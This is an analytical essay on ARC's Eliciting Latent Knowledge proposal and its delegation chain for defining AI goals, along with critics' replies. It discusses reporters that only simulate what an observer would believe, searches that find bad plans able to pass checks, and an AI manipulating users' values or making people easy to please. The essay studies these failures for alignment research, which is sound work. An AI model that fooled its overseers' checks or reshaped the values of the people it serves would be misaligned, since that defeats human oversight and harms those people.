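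Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris." This time people can explain his answer by saying that he knows it and is inclined to give it honestly. If someone has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that works out the answer and makes him say it, the AI would be plainly wrong to say that he answered because he learned it in school. People can make this distinction without knowing how memory works, because they only need to believe that Bob has a memory and that it produced the answer.

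The check therefore covers only what people ordinarily explain about one another. That is a lot, since people often explain behavior by memory, skill, affection and habit. But where they would attribute something to mood or luck, the check could miss an influence on someone's later judgment.

Some ordinary explanations are also wrong. Overseers who blame flu on miasma are using a concept that matches nothing in the AI's account of viruses. Christiano and colleagues would still like the AI to use the concept sensibly. If ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is people's only explanation for such clusters, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real does cause them. If a bioterrorist used the guest list to poison everyone on it, the AI should not blame miasma, even though the pattern of illness is the same.

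"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" would not accept miasma as a serious counterexample to a method for ELK, because the concept is too thin to support clear statements. But miasma still matters for the reduction, since people's ideas of health and personhood presumably contain mistakes too. A mistaken concept can still be useful if it tracks something real that explains a pattern people have noticed. "Alive" and "injured" do this very well. It is less obvious that "thinking clearly" does, and later delegates will depend more on that concept.

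ARC's last example shows how to proceed when the object itself is ambiguous. Someone asks an AI to create a strawberry on a plate from scratch. There may be no fact about which arrangements of atoms count as strawberries, so ARC's researchers don't expect a clear answer to "Is that really a strawberry?" and would instead ask where it came from. If the AI assembled it by methods that people can't understand, the closest explanation in human terms might be that some atoms happened to come together as a strawberry, which is very different from someone picking it from a plant.

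The AI might have made the plant too, by putting the correct DNA into something new. So the questioner asks where the plant came from, then the seed, then the plant the seed came from. Eventually they reach a plant that was alive before the AI did anything strange, and nobody doubts that it was a strawberry plant. Christiano and colleagues hope people could establish in a similar way that human reflection is working as it should.

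This is different from teaching an AI to recognize strawberries. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* describes a system that has to make burritos in a nanofactory, using files that specify the position of every atom in some known burritos. The system learns only from good examples so that it can identify a region with no edge cases and stay inside it. ARC shares that aim but relies on where a thing came from rather than what it resembles. A manufactured burrito might match the examples on everything the system measures and still be poisonous, whereas a strawberry from an unbroken line of ordinary plants will also have the usual properties that nobody thought to measure. ARC later tried to define the "reason" for a pattern precisely enough to search for it inside a model, as in *Finding gliders in the game of life*.

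For people, the procedure would start with the actual user and check whether tomorrow's candidate developed from that user in the ordinary way. Nobody has to define "human," because the chain starts with one. The difficulty is now deciding what counts as "ordinary." People will disagree about whether it is ordinary to grow a strawberry under lamps, with an AI-designed fertilizer, or from a gene-edited seed. The defender doesn't have to settle this, because someone who rejects all three methods can still have strawberries.

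### A small set with a short description

The argument depends on the freedom to refuse doubtful cases. Let A be the set of all acceptable ways for the next day to go, and S a smaller set that an AI can recognize. The AI can safely choose from S if every member of S is also in A (S ⊆ A), even if S leaves out many acceptable days. A description of S can be much shorter than a complete description of A, which might have to include everything people care about.

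Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives an example. Someone has a category in mind that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. "All odd numbers" fits these answers. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and is nearly as simple, but it includes nine numbers instead of infinitely many. "All prime numbers between 3 and 19" includes seven. If the category was really the primes, the rule about odd numbers from 3 to 19 wrongly includes only 9 and 15, while "all odd numbers" wrongly includes infinitely many. A learner could avoid all risk by accepting only the four numbers it was told belong, but then its rule would be just a list.

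A year after the ELK report, the researcher davidad relied on similar reasoning in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). The plan depends on what davidad calls the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that possible futures have some features that people can understand, each with a score of zero or less, and that it is feasible to keep all the scores close enough to zero for people to be reasonably confident that humanity will survive. davidad thought training an understandable model of the world was more plausible than eliciting latent knowledge from a system trained end to end.

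*Safety first*, an essay that collects davidad's remarks on the hypothesis, gives the example of a person who knows nothing about music but can still be confident that their hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. davidad hopes to find a comparable property, Q, for the whole world. Any future that satisfied every principle in humanity's coherent extrapolated volition would have Q, and in any future with Q, nobody would have killed everyone. Those two standards are very far apart, and Q only has to lie somewhere between them.

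This seems to contradict Yudkowsky's claim that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality. A wish for the Outcome Pump to do nothing is very short and adds no new danger, but it leaves the owner's mother to burn to death. Yudkowsky's claim is more plausible for wishes that have to accomplish something, and ARC's AI has to accomplish a lot, because it is competing for influence on behalf of the people it protects.

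The better reply is that a description can be short if it refers to something that already exists. Someone who can point to a strawberry plant doesn't need to write down the structure of a strawberry. *Value is complex and fragile* repeats Yudkowsky's conclusion about wishes, but it also notes that a brain is not infinitely complex. With a complete map of someone's brain, an AI could in principle compute how that person would judge a finite set of outcomes. ARC's chain refers to a living person and their ordinary day, which already contain much of the information Yudkowsky had in mind. That weakens the charge that the proposal is circular, because an AI can recognize a clear case of an ordinary day without a theory of what makes days good.

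The argument still holds only if S has members and an AI that stays within S can compete with one that doesn't. The check for membership must also keep working while a powerful AI searches for plans that pass it.

### Whether an ordinary future stays available

S starts with plenty of members, because billions of people had an unmistakably human day yesterday. But some people were already borderline cases before any AI did anything. *Value is complex and fragile* mentions a frozen head and Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman who spent fifteen years in what her doctors diagnosed as a persistent vegetative state and died in 2005 after a long court battle over her feeding tube. No AI caused her condition, and although one could say that something had gone wrong, a better plan could not always prevent such cases.

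ARC's premise is more plausible if it applies only to the people in the chain, because a user would not choose a delegate in a coma. Patients who will never be delegates still need care, and for them the plan relies on current moral standards, which divided Schiavo's own family. The AI could leave such decisions to the people who make them now. That might be acceptable, but somebody would still have to choose it as the policy for borderline cases.

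If every good future is clear, the user can rule out unclear futures, but a clear future may still be bad. Someone can be obviously alive, healthy and human while living under a dictator, so the user has to ask about much more than survival.

Staying within S may limit an AI less than one would expect. The restriction applies to what happens to people, so the AI can still build incomprehensible factories where nobody lives. It can even protect people by methods they don't understand, because Christiano and colleagues want to distinguish people who are safe for mysterious reasons from people who are dead while the cameras show them happy. They concede that an aligned AI, unlike an unaligned rival, has to understand "what we mean by 'safe' and how we want to evolve," and the second of these is a much larger task than noticing a missed meal.

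The premise that good plans avoid borderline cases is most likely to fail when an AI is under attack or far behind a competitor. Suppose an enemy releases an engineered disease, and the only defense is to alter everyone's immune cells in a way that no human understands. No ordinary future is available, so an AI that treated the check as a strict filter would have no plan it could accept. ARC's chain avoids this problem because the user picks a favorite from whatever candidates exist. But the user then has to compare people who have changed in unfamiliar ways with people who are dead, or perhaps with people who have changed in some other way. The argument was supposed to make such ambiguous comparisons unnecessary.

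How long the conditions must hold also matters. According to *Safety first*, davidad is optimistic about finding conditions that keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone finds a better solution, but relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. An AI can probably keep people's surroundings familiar for a few weeks, but ARC's chain may have to run for generations, during which technology and institutions change and fewer days resemble any that people have lived through.

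### Searching a billion bad plans

Suppose a check wrongly passes only one bad plan in a million. That is excellent for a person who considers ten plans, but an AI that searches through a billion bad plans will find about 1,000 that pass. The table shows how accurate the check would have to be, assuming its errors are independent.

| Bad plans that wrongly pass | Expected number among a billion bad plans | Chance that at least one passes |
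|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,000 | Practically certain |
| One in a billion | 1 | About 63% |
| One in a trillion | 0.001 | About 0.1% |

Whether the AI carries out a bad plan that passes depends on how many good plans there are and how the AI chooses among the plans that pass. If the same search also found 1,000 good plans and they all passed, half of the accepted plans would be bad. If the AI then picked the plan that gained the most influence, the bad ones might have an advantage, since some of them would not spend resources on keeping people safe. A clever search could also find a weakness in the check without going through a billion plans.

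Asking more questions helps only if the errors in the answers are independent. Two independent checks, each with an error rate of one in a million, would together pass about one bad plan in a trillion. But ARC's checks all depend on the same reporter. If that reporter is a human simulator, which reports what a person watching would believe, a plan that fools the person about the chair will probably also fool them about the camera. ARC's researchers therefore reject any training method if they can find one plausible case in which it fails. At this stage of the argument, they also assume that ELK has been solved, so the reporter would never give a plainly wrong answer when it had the information to answer correctly, however many plans the AI considered.

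Two sources of error remain. The AI may be honestly mistaken about what a plan will do, and a search for promising plans tends to select ones it is too optimistic about. People may also have failed to ask about whatever goes wrong. Christiano and colleagues explicitly say that ELK does not cover Goodharting, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once someone optimizes for it.

Yudkowsky uses an example from biology to show how easily people overlook a solution they would not choose themselves. Some biologists expected that selection between groups would lead animals to breed less when food was short. When an experimenter selected groups of beetles for small populations, the adults ate eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, which the biologists had not thought of. Someone who tries to list everything an AI must not do to people is likely to miss things in the same way. *Getting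 traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* expresses doubt that any finite set of rules would ensure humanity's safety.

ARC's questions about causal history are better designed than such a list because they accept a plan only if its history is shown to be ordinary. A rule against explosions prevents only explosions. A requirement that a firefighter carried the mother down the stairs, and that nothing else unusual happened to her, also excludes a fall from the window and many accidents that nobody imagined. But "nothing else unusual" only covers the level of detail at which people understand what is usual, as the example of Bob's random number shows. A search strong enough to exploit the remaining details could still find a bad plan with an ordinary-looking history. An ideal solution to narrow ELK would not prevent this, because the AI would not have said anything false.

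### People who want to change

A conservative check also rejects some changes that people want. One of ARC's warning signs is tiny computers controlling a person's neurons. A check that rejected every device that acts on neurons would also reject the electrodes that surgeons already implant to treat Parkinson's disease, which many patients are glad to have.

The patient's causal history can distinguish the cases. She read about the operation, talked to a surgeon, agreed to it, and now has a device that does what the surgeon described. People can understand this history, and it is very different from someone putting the device there while she slept. An AI could therefore accept changes that people knowingly choose. But people can agree because someone misled or pressured them, so the check now needs an account of genuine agreement, which is a more value-laden idea than "same chair."

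davidad's approach leads to a similar problem. It would formalize safety with boundaries known as Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside, so that each side affects the other only through the blanket. The AI would have to respect the boundaries around people. *Safety first* reports davidad's view that this could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably could not be used to keep them from dying of cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary and treating it would mean crossing.

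This fits poorly with davidad's hope that every future in line with humanity's extrapolated volition would have the property Q. People would surely endorse some futures in which an AI cures cancer, but those futures lack Q if Q rules out the cure. One could make an exception for patients who agree to treatment, but that brings back the problem of deciding what counts as agreement. The alternative is to accept that the check excludes some very good futures and to use it only until people have something better.

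Uploading, which means running a person's mind on a computer, is a harder case. Someone might want it very much and understand every step of the procedure, but everyone involved may still be unsure whether the program would be the same person, or a person at all. A conservative AI would not offer such a program as a delegate, so a person who wanted to upload would have to wait and might die first.

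ARC's plan allows the rules to change. Each delegate chooses the next, so people who had thought about uploading for twenty years could decide to trust an uploaded successor. The early restriction would delay that choice without ruling it out. This flexibility is the best answer to the complaint that a simple check locks in a narrow idea of humanity. It also means the check protects the chain only as long as the delegates want it to. If one of them approves a harmful enhancement, the altered person chooses the next delegate, and later delegates are no longer connected to the original user by an ordinary history.

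Competition adds practical pressure in the same direction, because people who wait may lose influence if others accept enhancements that make them much more capable. Christiano and colleagues say their main priority is to keep people who take the conservative approach competitive, so that those people don't become irrelevant. An AI could try to do this by acting for them while they remain unenhanced. Whether that would work depends on how much an unenhanced person with a very capable AI gives up by insisting on understanding what happens to them.

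### Missing facts and unsettled questions

In most of ARC's examples, people lack a fact that the AI has. For example, someone swapped the chair, and an honest answer would settle the matter. Other questions stay open even when everyone has all the facts. If a machine takes a diamond apart atom by atom and puts it back together, someone could know where every atom was throughout and still not know whether to call it the same diamond.

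Eliciting an AI's knowledge helps with missing facts, but when the facts don't settle a question, the best one can do is avoid needing an answer. A reporter could answer "yes," "no" or "ambiguous," and a planner protecting the diamond could accept only plans that receive a clear "yes." The planner would then leave the diamond alone or put a guard at the door, and nobody would have to decide whether a diamond rebuilt by a machine is still the same diamond. The reporter would still have to recognize which cases are clear. The line between clear and ambiguous cases is itself blurry, but a cautious designer can stay well away from it.

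A skeptic can object that there may be no such state as simply knowing all the facts, because people's judgments can depend on how they learn them, as with the ideal advisors. An AI might try to average over many ways of informing someone, which is reasonable where people tend to settle on a few sensible answers. On other subjects, people care about how they receive and weigh information, and might consider a plain average biased. On questions where people don't converge at all, a good AI would give human judgment little weight because it is unreliable.

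This is less damaging than it looks, because ARC counts only unambiguously bad answers as failures. If some reasonable way of presenting the facts would lead a person to agree with an answer, that answer is probably acceptable. To defeat the argument, a critic needs a case in which people would judge differently depending on how they learned the facts, and in which the AI picking the wrong judgment would be catastrophic. Whether someone replaced the user with a double does not seem to be such a case.

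Such cases may be rare among plans that people come up with themselves. They could be much more common among plans that an AI selects, because a search for plans that people will approve can lead toward the limits of human judgment, where approval depends on how a plan is presented. This gives the delegation chain a weakness that the SmartVault does not have. A question about the diamond has a factual answer, but a user choosing between two versions of tomorrow also has to form a preference. The AI could answer every question honestly while the order of its answers determined which version the user preferred.

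## December 2021: the trouble with "uncorrupted" deliberation

People only need answers about events they already understand to check whether tomorrow's user has eaten or been replaced by a double. Checking whether the user is still thinking well is harder, as Christiano and colleagues concede in an appendix on subtle manipulation that its victims would not notice. A user looking 24 hours ahead can tell that nobody has shot them, but may not be able to tell that a clever acquaintance has talked them into a position they wouldn't really endorse, or that they have caught a virus that will slowly replace their values and has almost no other symptoms.

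Such changes can do lasting damage in a delegation chain. A delegate who missed a meal can complain, and the AI can take the complaint into account, but one whose values have changed may be content and will use those new values to choose the next delegate.

### Chance and clever plans

The AI may honestly attribute to chance anything that people can't explain, as with Bob's random number. That includes harmless accidents, such as a stray thought, but also thoughts that someone planted by a method beyond human understanding. Christiano and colleagues write that ELK can't distinguish noise from "a clever plan that works for reasons you don't understand."

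The direct remedy would be to ask the AI whether anything the user would disapprove of is influencing the user's decisions. Since that takes ambitious elicitation, ARC's researchers decided not to ask the AI about subtle manipulation. The AI would not even have to mention that a person's neurons are full of tiny machines that could affect when the neurons fire, if the machines aren't doing much at the moment.

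They rely instead on subtle manipulation being rare by default. A conversation or a virus picked at random is very unlikely to turn someone into a devoted maker of paperclips. If one does, somebody probably searched through many options to find it.

### One advertisement in a thousand

In ARC's example, a brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second ad to maximize the number of paperclips in the world. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Nothing in those five years of thought looks wrong, even to the viewer. An AI that defers to the viewer's considered judgment will conclude that the ad was good for them.

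Suppose there were 1,000 ads the viewer could have seen, and only the marketer's has this effect. The remedy then has three steps:

1. Today's user looks at the 1,000 possible worlds, one for each ad, and has no strong preference among them.
2. The AI predicts what the user would conclude in each world after years of reflection.
3. The AI rates each possible future by the average of those 1,000 conclusions, and ignores which ad actually plays.

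Suppose the converted viewer would give a future full of paperclips 100 points and an ordinary good future 0. The other 999 versions would give the paperclip future 0 and the ordinary one 90. If the AI consults only the viewer who saw the marketer's ad, paperclips win by 100 to 0. If it averages over all 1,000, the ordinary future wins by 89.9 to 0.1. Averaging doesn't require the user to find out how the ad works, or even that anyone manipulated them.

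A user has good reason to distrust the rare conclusion. Suppose the user initially thinks there is a 1% chance that someone is choosing ads to create paperclip enthusiasts, and that anyone doing so would certainly succeed. If nobody is doing so, a random ad has a 0.1% chance of creating one. By Bayes' rule, a user who becomes an enthusiast should then think it about 91% likely that somebody chose the ad for that purpose.

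Averaging also helps with an older worry about extrapolated volition, that a person's mood when they hear an argument may determine whether they come to trust it. A conclusion that depends on mood will appear in only some of the possible worlds. If 400 versions of the user reach one conclusion, 350 another and 250 a third, the AI learns that the question is still open and can avoid doing anything irreversible.

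With a plain average, one extreme score can decide the result. If the converted viewer gives the paperclip future a million points, that future's average rises to 1,000 and it wins easily. The AI would have to cap the scores or count votes instead. This is the chain's unsolved problem of how to combine the scores of people who disagree.

### Choosing which worlds to compare

The AI also needs to compare the right set of worlds. Suppose it is deciding whether to lock the user's door, and the marketer's ad will play on television either way. Every version of the user in those worlds will then love paperclips, so the average will favor paperclips. The AI has to consider what would have happened if the marketer had chosen differently to notice anything unusual.

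Christiano and colleagues therefore expand the comparison to include actions that adversaries could take. They hope that an AI as sophisticated as the attacker can work out the consequences of the attacker's options, particularly which ones lead people to value paperclips. A less capable AI might know only that an attacker exists and roughly what the attacker wants. They hope this AI can use the same abstract reasoning that predicts the attack to estimate what would have happened without one. They call this "plausible but far from certain."

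Counterfactuals, or statements about what would have happened, are hard to define precisely when they concern a deliberate choice. The marketer picked this ad because he wanted converts. If he had picked a harmless one, it might have been by mistake, or because he had wanted something else all along, and those worlds differ in other ways too. ARC's researchers thought it "fairly plausible" that counterfactuals would remain an open problem for indirect normativity even if they solved narrow ELK. They knew of no other approach to alignment that needed counterfactuals for similar reasons, so they couldn't tell whether existing work on counterfactuals would help.

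It is also unclear how to count the possibilities. If the marketer produced 900 of the 1,000 ads, most versions of the user will love paperclips. Counting every conceivable ad instead would mean counting almost entirely meaningless noise. Whether manipulation is rare depends on how we sample possible worlds, and an attacker with enough influence can make it common among the likely ones.

An attacker can also exploit the requirement that the worlds look equally good. Suppose the marketer's ad comes with a coupon for a free breakfast. The viewer who sees it has a slightly better day than the other 999, and a user in a delegation chain might prefer one delegate to another for a reason like a good breakfast. If the AI compares only worlds that are exactly as good, it has nothing to compare with the world where the viewer sees the marketer's ad. The rule therefore has to include worlds that are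 nearly as good, and someone has to decide how much local benefit the user should give up to avoid an influence they can't detect.

ARC's researchers wrote that formalizing the method involves "a ton of complications" and that finding out whether it works would take much more research. They considered it their best guess, and plausible enough that they didn't want to reject an approach to ELK merely because that approach can't recognize subtle manipulation.

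### Good arguments are rare too

An unusual conclusion can also be correct. A person might come to care about the suffering of farm animals only if they got to know one particular friend who explains the matter unusually well. If that friend appears in one of 1,000 equally attractive worlds, averaging will discount what the person learned from her just as it discounts the love of paperclips.

A reader raised this in the discussion after publication, and the reply was that the method would filter out helpful arguments along with manipulative ones. If it works, it removes any influence that greatly changes the user's values unless the user specifically wanted that influence. Food gets through the filter because people specifically want food, rather than seeing it as one arrangement of atoms among many. Arguments can get through too, if the user has preferences about which ones to hear. But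 the method won't help users who can't decide whether a friend is being helpful or manipulative, or even define the difference.

The same reply listed some ways to manage without a definition. People could reflect separately until they were wise enough to judge who is safe to talk to. They could talk only to people they trust, or commit early to not using powerful AI advisors, though it might soon be too late for that. Each option has drawbacks. In a related discussion, another reader worried that small groups of people who trust one another might keep thinking well but be unable to share what they learned, because outsiders couldn't tell an honest insight from an attack.

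A user could ask the AI to apply people's ordinary standards for persuasion, but those standards developed among speakers of roughly equal ability. The philosopher Christian Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024) that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another. If he is right, an AI that ruled out only what people already count as manipulation would allow too much. The delegates would need a better account of manipulation near the start of the chain, before the reflection that was supposed to make them wise.

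### The air people are used to

ARC's researchers give the most serious counterexample to their own rule. Suppose people think clearly only in air of a certain composition and pressure. If someone changes the mixture slightly, nobody feels ill, but over many years people slowly lose their judgment. By the time their conclusions are strange, their lives are so different from ours that an observer from today can't tell that anything has gone wrong.

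Now suppose the AI considers 1,000 possible atmospheres that today's user can't tell apart, and only the ordinary one keeps people sane. People in the other 999 eventually agree on some terrible project, which the sane version of the user rejects. The sane verdict is the unusual one, so averaging leads the AI to disregard it.

| | Advertisements | Atmospheres |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds the user finds equally good | 1,000 | 1,000 |
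| Worlds in which the user reaches the unusual verdict | 1 | 1 |
| Why that verdict is unusual | The marketer chose an ad that would change the viewer | People evolved in this air and reason well only in it |
| Verdict the average favors | Paperclips are bad | The terrible project is good |
| Is the average right? | Yes | No |

The example depends on the damaged people agreeing with one another. If each of the 999 went mad in a different way, no project would get more than one vote. But the sane verdict would also get only one vote, so the AI would still have no reason to prefer it.

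Since the numbers are identical, no rule that only counts verdicts can get both cases right. Christiano and colleagues draw the same conclusion. An unusual verdict may come from a very specific situation that an adversary arranged, or from one that human reasoning requires, and averaging can't distinguish the two. So the AI also needs a standard for which conditions are right for human thought. If that standard depends on knowing which thoughts are good, the definition is circular.

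They answer by treating the average as a presumption that certain arguments can overcome. One such argument is that a situation is closer than the alternatives to the environment people are adapted to, and so is more likely to turn out well. The AI can follow the rule of thumb that people and groups should, where possible, keep living in the kinds of conditions they are adapted to. It doesn't have to know why unfamiliar air damages judgment. When every option is new, it looks for the closest match.

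They reject the simpler rule of trusting whatever would have happened without the AI's intervention, because sophisticated adversaries may already have shaped what happens by default. The marketer's ad, for example, would have played without the AI too.

This answer relies on a real difference between the two cases. The marketer tailored the ad to the viewer, while people evolved to suit the air. An AI could learn this from history and biology without judging whether either verdict is good.

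### Whether "like" is a factual matter

The answer now depends on what it means for one environment to be like another. Measuring how much has changed doesn't work, even for air. Replacing 1% of the air with argon changes it ten times as much as replacing 0.1% with carbon monoxide, but the argon is harmless and the carbon monoxide can kill within hours. We have to know what each gas does to people to say which air is more like ordinary air in the sense that matters here.

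Physiology can supply that knowledge without any theory of value. Leaded gasoline is a real case that resembles ARC's imaginary one. For much of the twentieth century, cars released lead, which damages children's brains, into the air of most cities. Few people breathing it could have noticed the effect on themselves. Researchers found the effect by comparing children's lead levels with their test scores and behavior, and hardly anyone needed a philosophical argument to accept that lower scores were bad.

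That is encouraging for ARC because it suggests that agreed tests can detect some kinds of damage to thinking. An AI could check whether people in a new environment still remember what happened last week, do arithmetic, notice contradictions and admit mistakes. But the damage in ARC's example need not affect any of these abilities. If a person reasons as well as ever but slowly comes to care about different things, the tests will show no change. We need a view about which changes in values are improvements to decide whether this person is more like a patient with lead poisoning or someone who has grown up.

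The lead example also raises the question of which past to use as a baseline. An AI that tried to preserve the conditions of 1970 would have preserved the lead. One that tried to restore the conditions in which humans evolved would have removed it, but might also have favored small foraging bands over cities with schools and libraries. People who want clean air and literacy without hunger and infant deaths are choosing among features of the past, and it isn't obvious how to do that without deciding which features helped people think well.

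A defender can try to avoid the choice by keeping the status quo and changing it only slowly. Christiano and colleagues suggest something close to this, in which an unsure AI could isolate people from some kinds of change or agree with other AIs to slow change down. They expect fairly unsophisticated reasoning to be good enough at first, because an atmosphere, unlike a marketer, doesn't look for weaknesses in that reasoning.

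The approach works well for air, which people can leave alone, but less well for education, work, friendship and public debate. In a world with powerful AI, these have already changed, and people will have to choose among several new arrangements. Suppose one gives everyone an AI tutor that knows them intimately, and another bans such tutors but leaves people with far more leisure than any earlier generation. The first is closer to the past in how hard people work and the second in whom they learn from, and we can't settle by measurement which similarity matters more for good judgment.

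So averaging alone is circular in the critics' sense, because it gives the right answer only if someone has already identified the conditions in which people reason well. Appealing to familiar conditions makes it only partly circular. "The surroundings in which people have so far managed to learn from their mistakes" refers to something that exists, much as "a strawberry from this plant" does, and nobody has to write out a theory of value to use it. But the phrase only identifies where people have reasoned in the past. We still have to assume that they reasoned well enough there to deserve deference, which is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann called normative. This assumption is modest while life stays familiar, but becomes more demanding as the alternatives grow stranger.

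ARC's researchers saw the atmosphere problem as a general challenge that humanity will face if technology changes people's surroundings quickly, with or without a well-designed AI, and not as part of alignment. That is a reasonable way to divide up the research, but the proposal still has the difficulty, because the delegation chain defines the AI's goal by what people conclude, and the goal will be wrong if they deliberate in bad conditions.

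### A small chance of error every day

Even without an attacker or a change in the air, people can go wrong at many points in a long chain. Suppose that each day the user has the same chance, p, of changing for the worse in a way no later delegate can undo. The probability that the chain is still intact after n days is then (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Daily chance of irreversible corruption | Intact after 10,000 days (about 27 years) | Intact after 100 years |
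|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | Practically none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 69% |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 96% |

If the risk of corruption is 0.1% a day, only about one chain in 22,000 stays uncorrupted for 10,000 days. For even half the chains to last that long, the daily risk has to be below about 1 in 14,000. A local check that looks excellent on any single day could therefore be far too weak over the whole chain, and nobody knows the real rate.

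The formula assumes that each day's risk is independent of the others and the same for everyone, which could make the result too pessimistic. If half of all people face a daily risk of 0.2% and the rest face none, the average risk on the first day is still 0.1%, but half the chains survive indefinitely. The assumption could also hide the danger that, if everyone relies on the same AI advisor, a flaw in it could corrupt every chain on the same day. Averaging over possible worlds would miss the flaw if it was present in all of them.

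Whether people can recover matters even more. If the daily risk stays at 0.1% but a corrupted person has a 1% chance of recovering each day, then in the long run about 91% of people will be uncorrupted on any given day. The frightening figure in the table comes almost entirely from the assumption that corruption is irreversible.

People disagree about how common irreversible corruption is. *Decoupling deliberation from competition* is an essay on keeping people's thinking about what they want separate from their struggles for money and power. One participant in the discussion of the essay saw little empirical support for the idea that permanent backsliding would be widespread. The same comment describes a rosy view, in which a few people go wrong and competition weeds them out, and a pessimistic one, in which nearly everyone goes wrong and only competition makes progress possible.

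On the pessimistic view, ARC's plan could make matters worse. Today, a community with foolish ideas may change them because it grows poor, loses its young people to its neighbors, or loses a war. An AI that keeps the community safe and prosperous would remove those pressures, leaving people to correct their ideas by reasoning alone. That might still be an improvement, since competition also rewards ideas that are merely useful for winning.

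Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run the same risk. They compare ordinary life to a bucket brigade, a line of people passing buckets of water toward a fire. Everyone makes choices today that affect who they will be tomorrow, and any hope of eventually reaching good conclusions depends on each version of a person handing over to the next. With an AI, people could be as cautious about growth and change as they are now. The researchers admit it is "not at all clear" that the process leads somewhere good, but they think people would face basically the same question without AI.

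This is a good reply to anyone who demands a guarantee, since no way of living offers one. But the comparison with ordinary life holds only if the AI doesn't raise the daily risk. The AI in the chain searches through thousands of versions of tomorrow for the one whose inhabitants will approve of a plan, which nobody does in ordinary life. Such a search can find the rare day that corrupts someone far more often than chance would. Powerful AI may also change how people think simply by talking to them, and researchers have since begun to measure this effect.

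### Judges from another future

The AI itself may have a reason to manipulate people. ARC wants it to carry out complex plans to gain influence, and wants to rate those plans by how happy future people would be with the results. The AI could find it much easier to produce future people who are delighted with whatever they get than to earn money in a competitive economy.

Christiano and colleagues try to prevent this with decoupled evaluation, in which people judge a possible future that they are not in. They describe it as a special case of Everitt's 2018 proposal for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A person in one possible future asks today's AI what would happen in another, much as the owner of the SmartVault judges a plan from predicted footage and the answers to questions.

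Suppose the AI is considering two plans, one leading to future A and the other to future B. In future A, it has earned real resources for people. In future B, it has earned very little but has made everyone easy to please. People in each future rate both futures from 0 to 10.

| | Rating by people in A | Rating by people in B |
|---|---|---|
| Future A | 7 | 10 |
| Future B | 2 | 10 |

If people rate only their own future, B beats A by 10 to 7, and the AI learns to manipulate them. If they rate only the other future, A wins by 10 to 2, and making the people in B easier to please can no longer help B, because they don't rate it.

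ARC's researchers said this approach has serious complications. The judges may have different preferences from the people in the future they are judging. Someone from a future of crowded cities might give a poor rating to a future of quiet villages, even if its inhabitants love it. The AI could also manipulate people into rating other futures too low. If it teaches the people in B to despise A, they will rate A at 0, and B will win 2 to 0. Avoiding this requires unmanipulated judges, so decoupled evaluation still depends on averaging or some other way of finding them. ARC's researchers nevertheless thought the basic idea could probably work.

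### What Christiano conceded

In the discussion of the ELK report, a reader who had criticized Christiano's 2012 scheme asked what the new version was meant to improve. Christiano answered that the old one relied on imaginary people in circumstances very unlike real life, who might reach bad conclusions or at least different ones from ours. The new version needs predictions only about people who live in the real world and have an AI to defend them. Ideally, nobody in the chain would notice that their world isn't one the AI would actually bring about and conclude that they must be one of the people deciding what it should want.

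The reader questioned whether the AI could make these predictions, because an AI that seeks power only needs to predict likely futures, while a long series of delegates might lead to someone in a very unlikely and unfamiliar world. Christiano replied that he wanted to delegate to people who closely resemble those who will really exist. He was worried about very alien people too, partly because they might behave strangely.

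The reader also asked how anyone would get a distant delegate's opinion on today's decision when the delegate is busy with their own life. One could copy the delegate into a virtual environment and explain the situation, but the copy would then know it wasn't living in the real world. Christiano preferred to ask people only about their own futures, as if they were giving their AI its next instructions.

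Suppose an AI predicts that, if it follows a certain plan, people will spend fifty years working out what they want and then ask it to build that. It won't be able to, because it failed to gather enough resources early on, and they will say they are disappointed. The AI takes their disappointment as a reason to choose a different plan now. The people in the prediction never have to compare their world with another one, and they don't know that their complaint will make the AI abandon the plan that leads to it.

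This arrangement depends on their ignorance, and Christiano doubted it would last. People may become wiser and realize that something in their past was bad. They may also realize that if they report it, the AI will steer toward a different past and they will never exist. Someone who cares about their own life could then say that everything is fine. "I don't really think the strong form of this can work out," he wrote, and he wasn't sure how to handle the problem.

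He thought that regrets about how people had reflected early on would be a problem for any approach. A problem more specific to his approach arises when people dislike something the AI did but keep quiet to protect themselves. More generally, people might look for signs that a possible future is theirs and prefer it for that reason. In the example with two futures, people in each future would then rate the other at 0, and the AI would have no reason to prefer the plan that earns real resources. Letting people judge their own future could restore that incentive, but it would also bring back the incentive to manipulate them.

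Christiano believed that these problems were even more severe for many other ways of defining values, and that the proposals that seemed to avoid them were just very vague about what "values" means. This is a fair criticism of the alternatives, but his own proposal still has a conflict between discouraging manipulation and learning from people's regrets. ARC's researchers raised further doubts in the following years.

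## 2022: critics of the plan and replies to them

ARC asked other researchers to join in, and over the following year many wrote about what they thought the plan left out. They worried about whether an AI would keep any goal that people gave it, whether its honest answers would contain what people needed to know, and whether human concepts refer to anything in an AI's model of the world. These worries were more common than objections to the delegation chain itself, which few researchers made. The remaining difficulty is in a different place in each of these worries, so they are a good test of the charge that ARC moved the difficulty without reducing it.

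### Soares: the reporter may fail when it matters

In his July 2022 review, Soares worried mainly about what happens when an AI suddenly becomes much more capable. He compared this to human evolution. Natural selection improved our ancestors by changing their genes, but once people began to build up knowledge through culture, their abilities grew much faster than their genes changed. Developers train today's models by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers a little at a time. If an AI started to improve mainly in some other way, a reporter trained to keep up with those small adjustments could fail when people most needed it.

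He also doubted that a reporter could follow the AI's concepts. Suppose breeders want animals that care about passing on their genes, and they scan the animals' brains throughout evolution. They identify hunger, work out what the visual system does, and plan to correct the animals' motives once the animals are smart enough to understand reproduction. They can learn little from this success about the far stranger minds that come next. A reporter that could make sense of such a mind might have to be very capable, so people might need the dangerous kind of AI before they could build the safeguard against it.

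Neither objection is about value specification, since both would apply even if someone gave ARC a perfect definition of a good goal.

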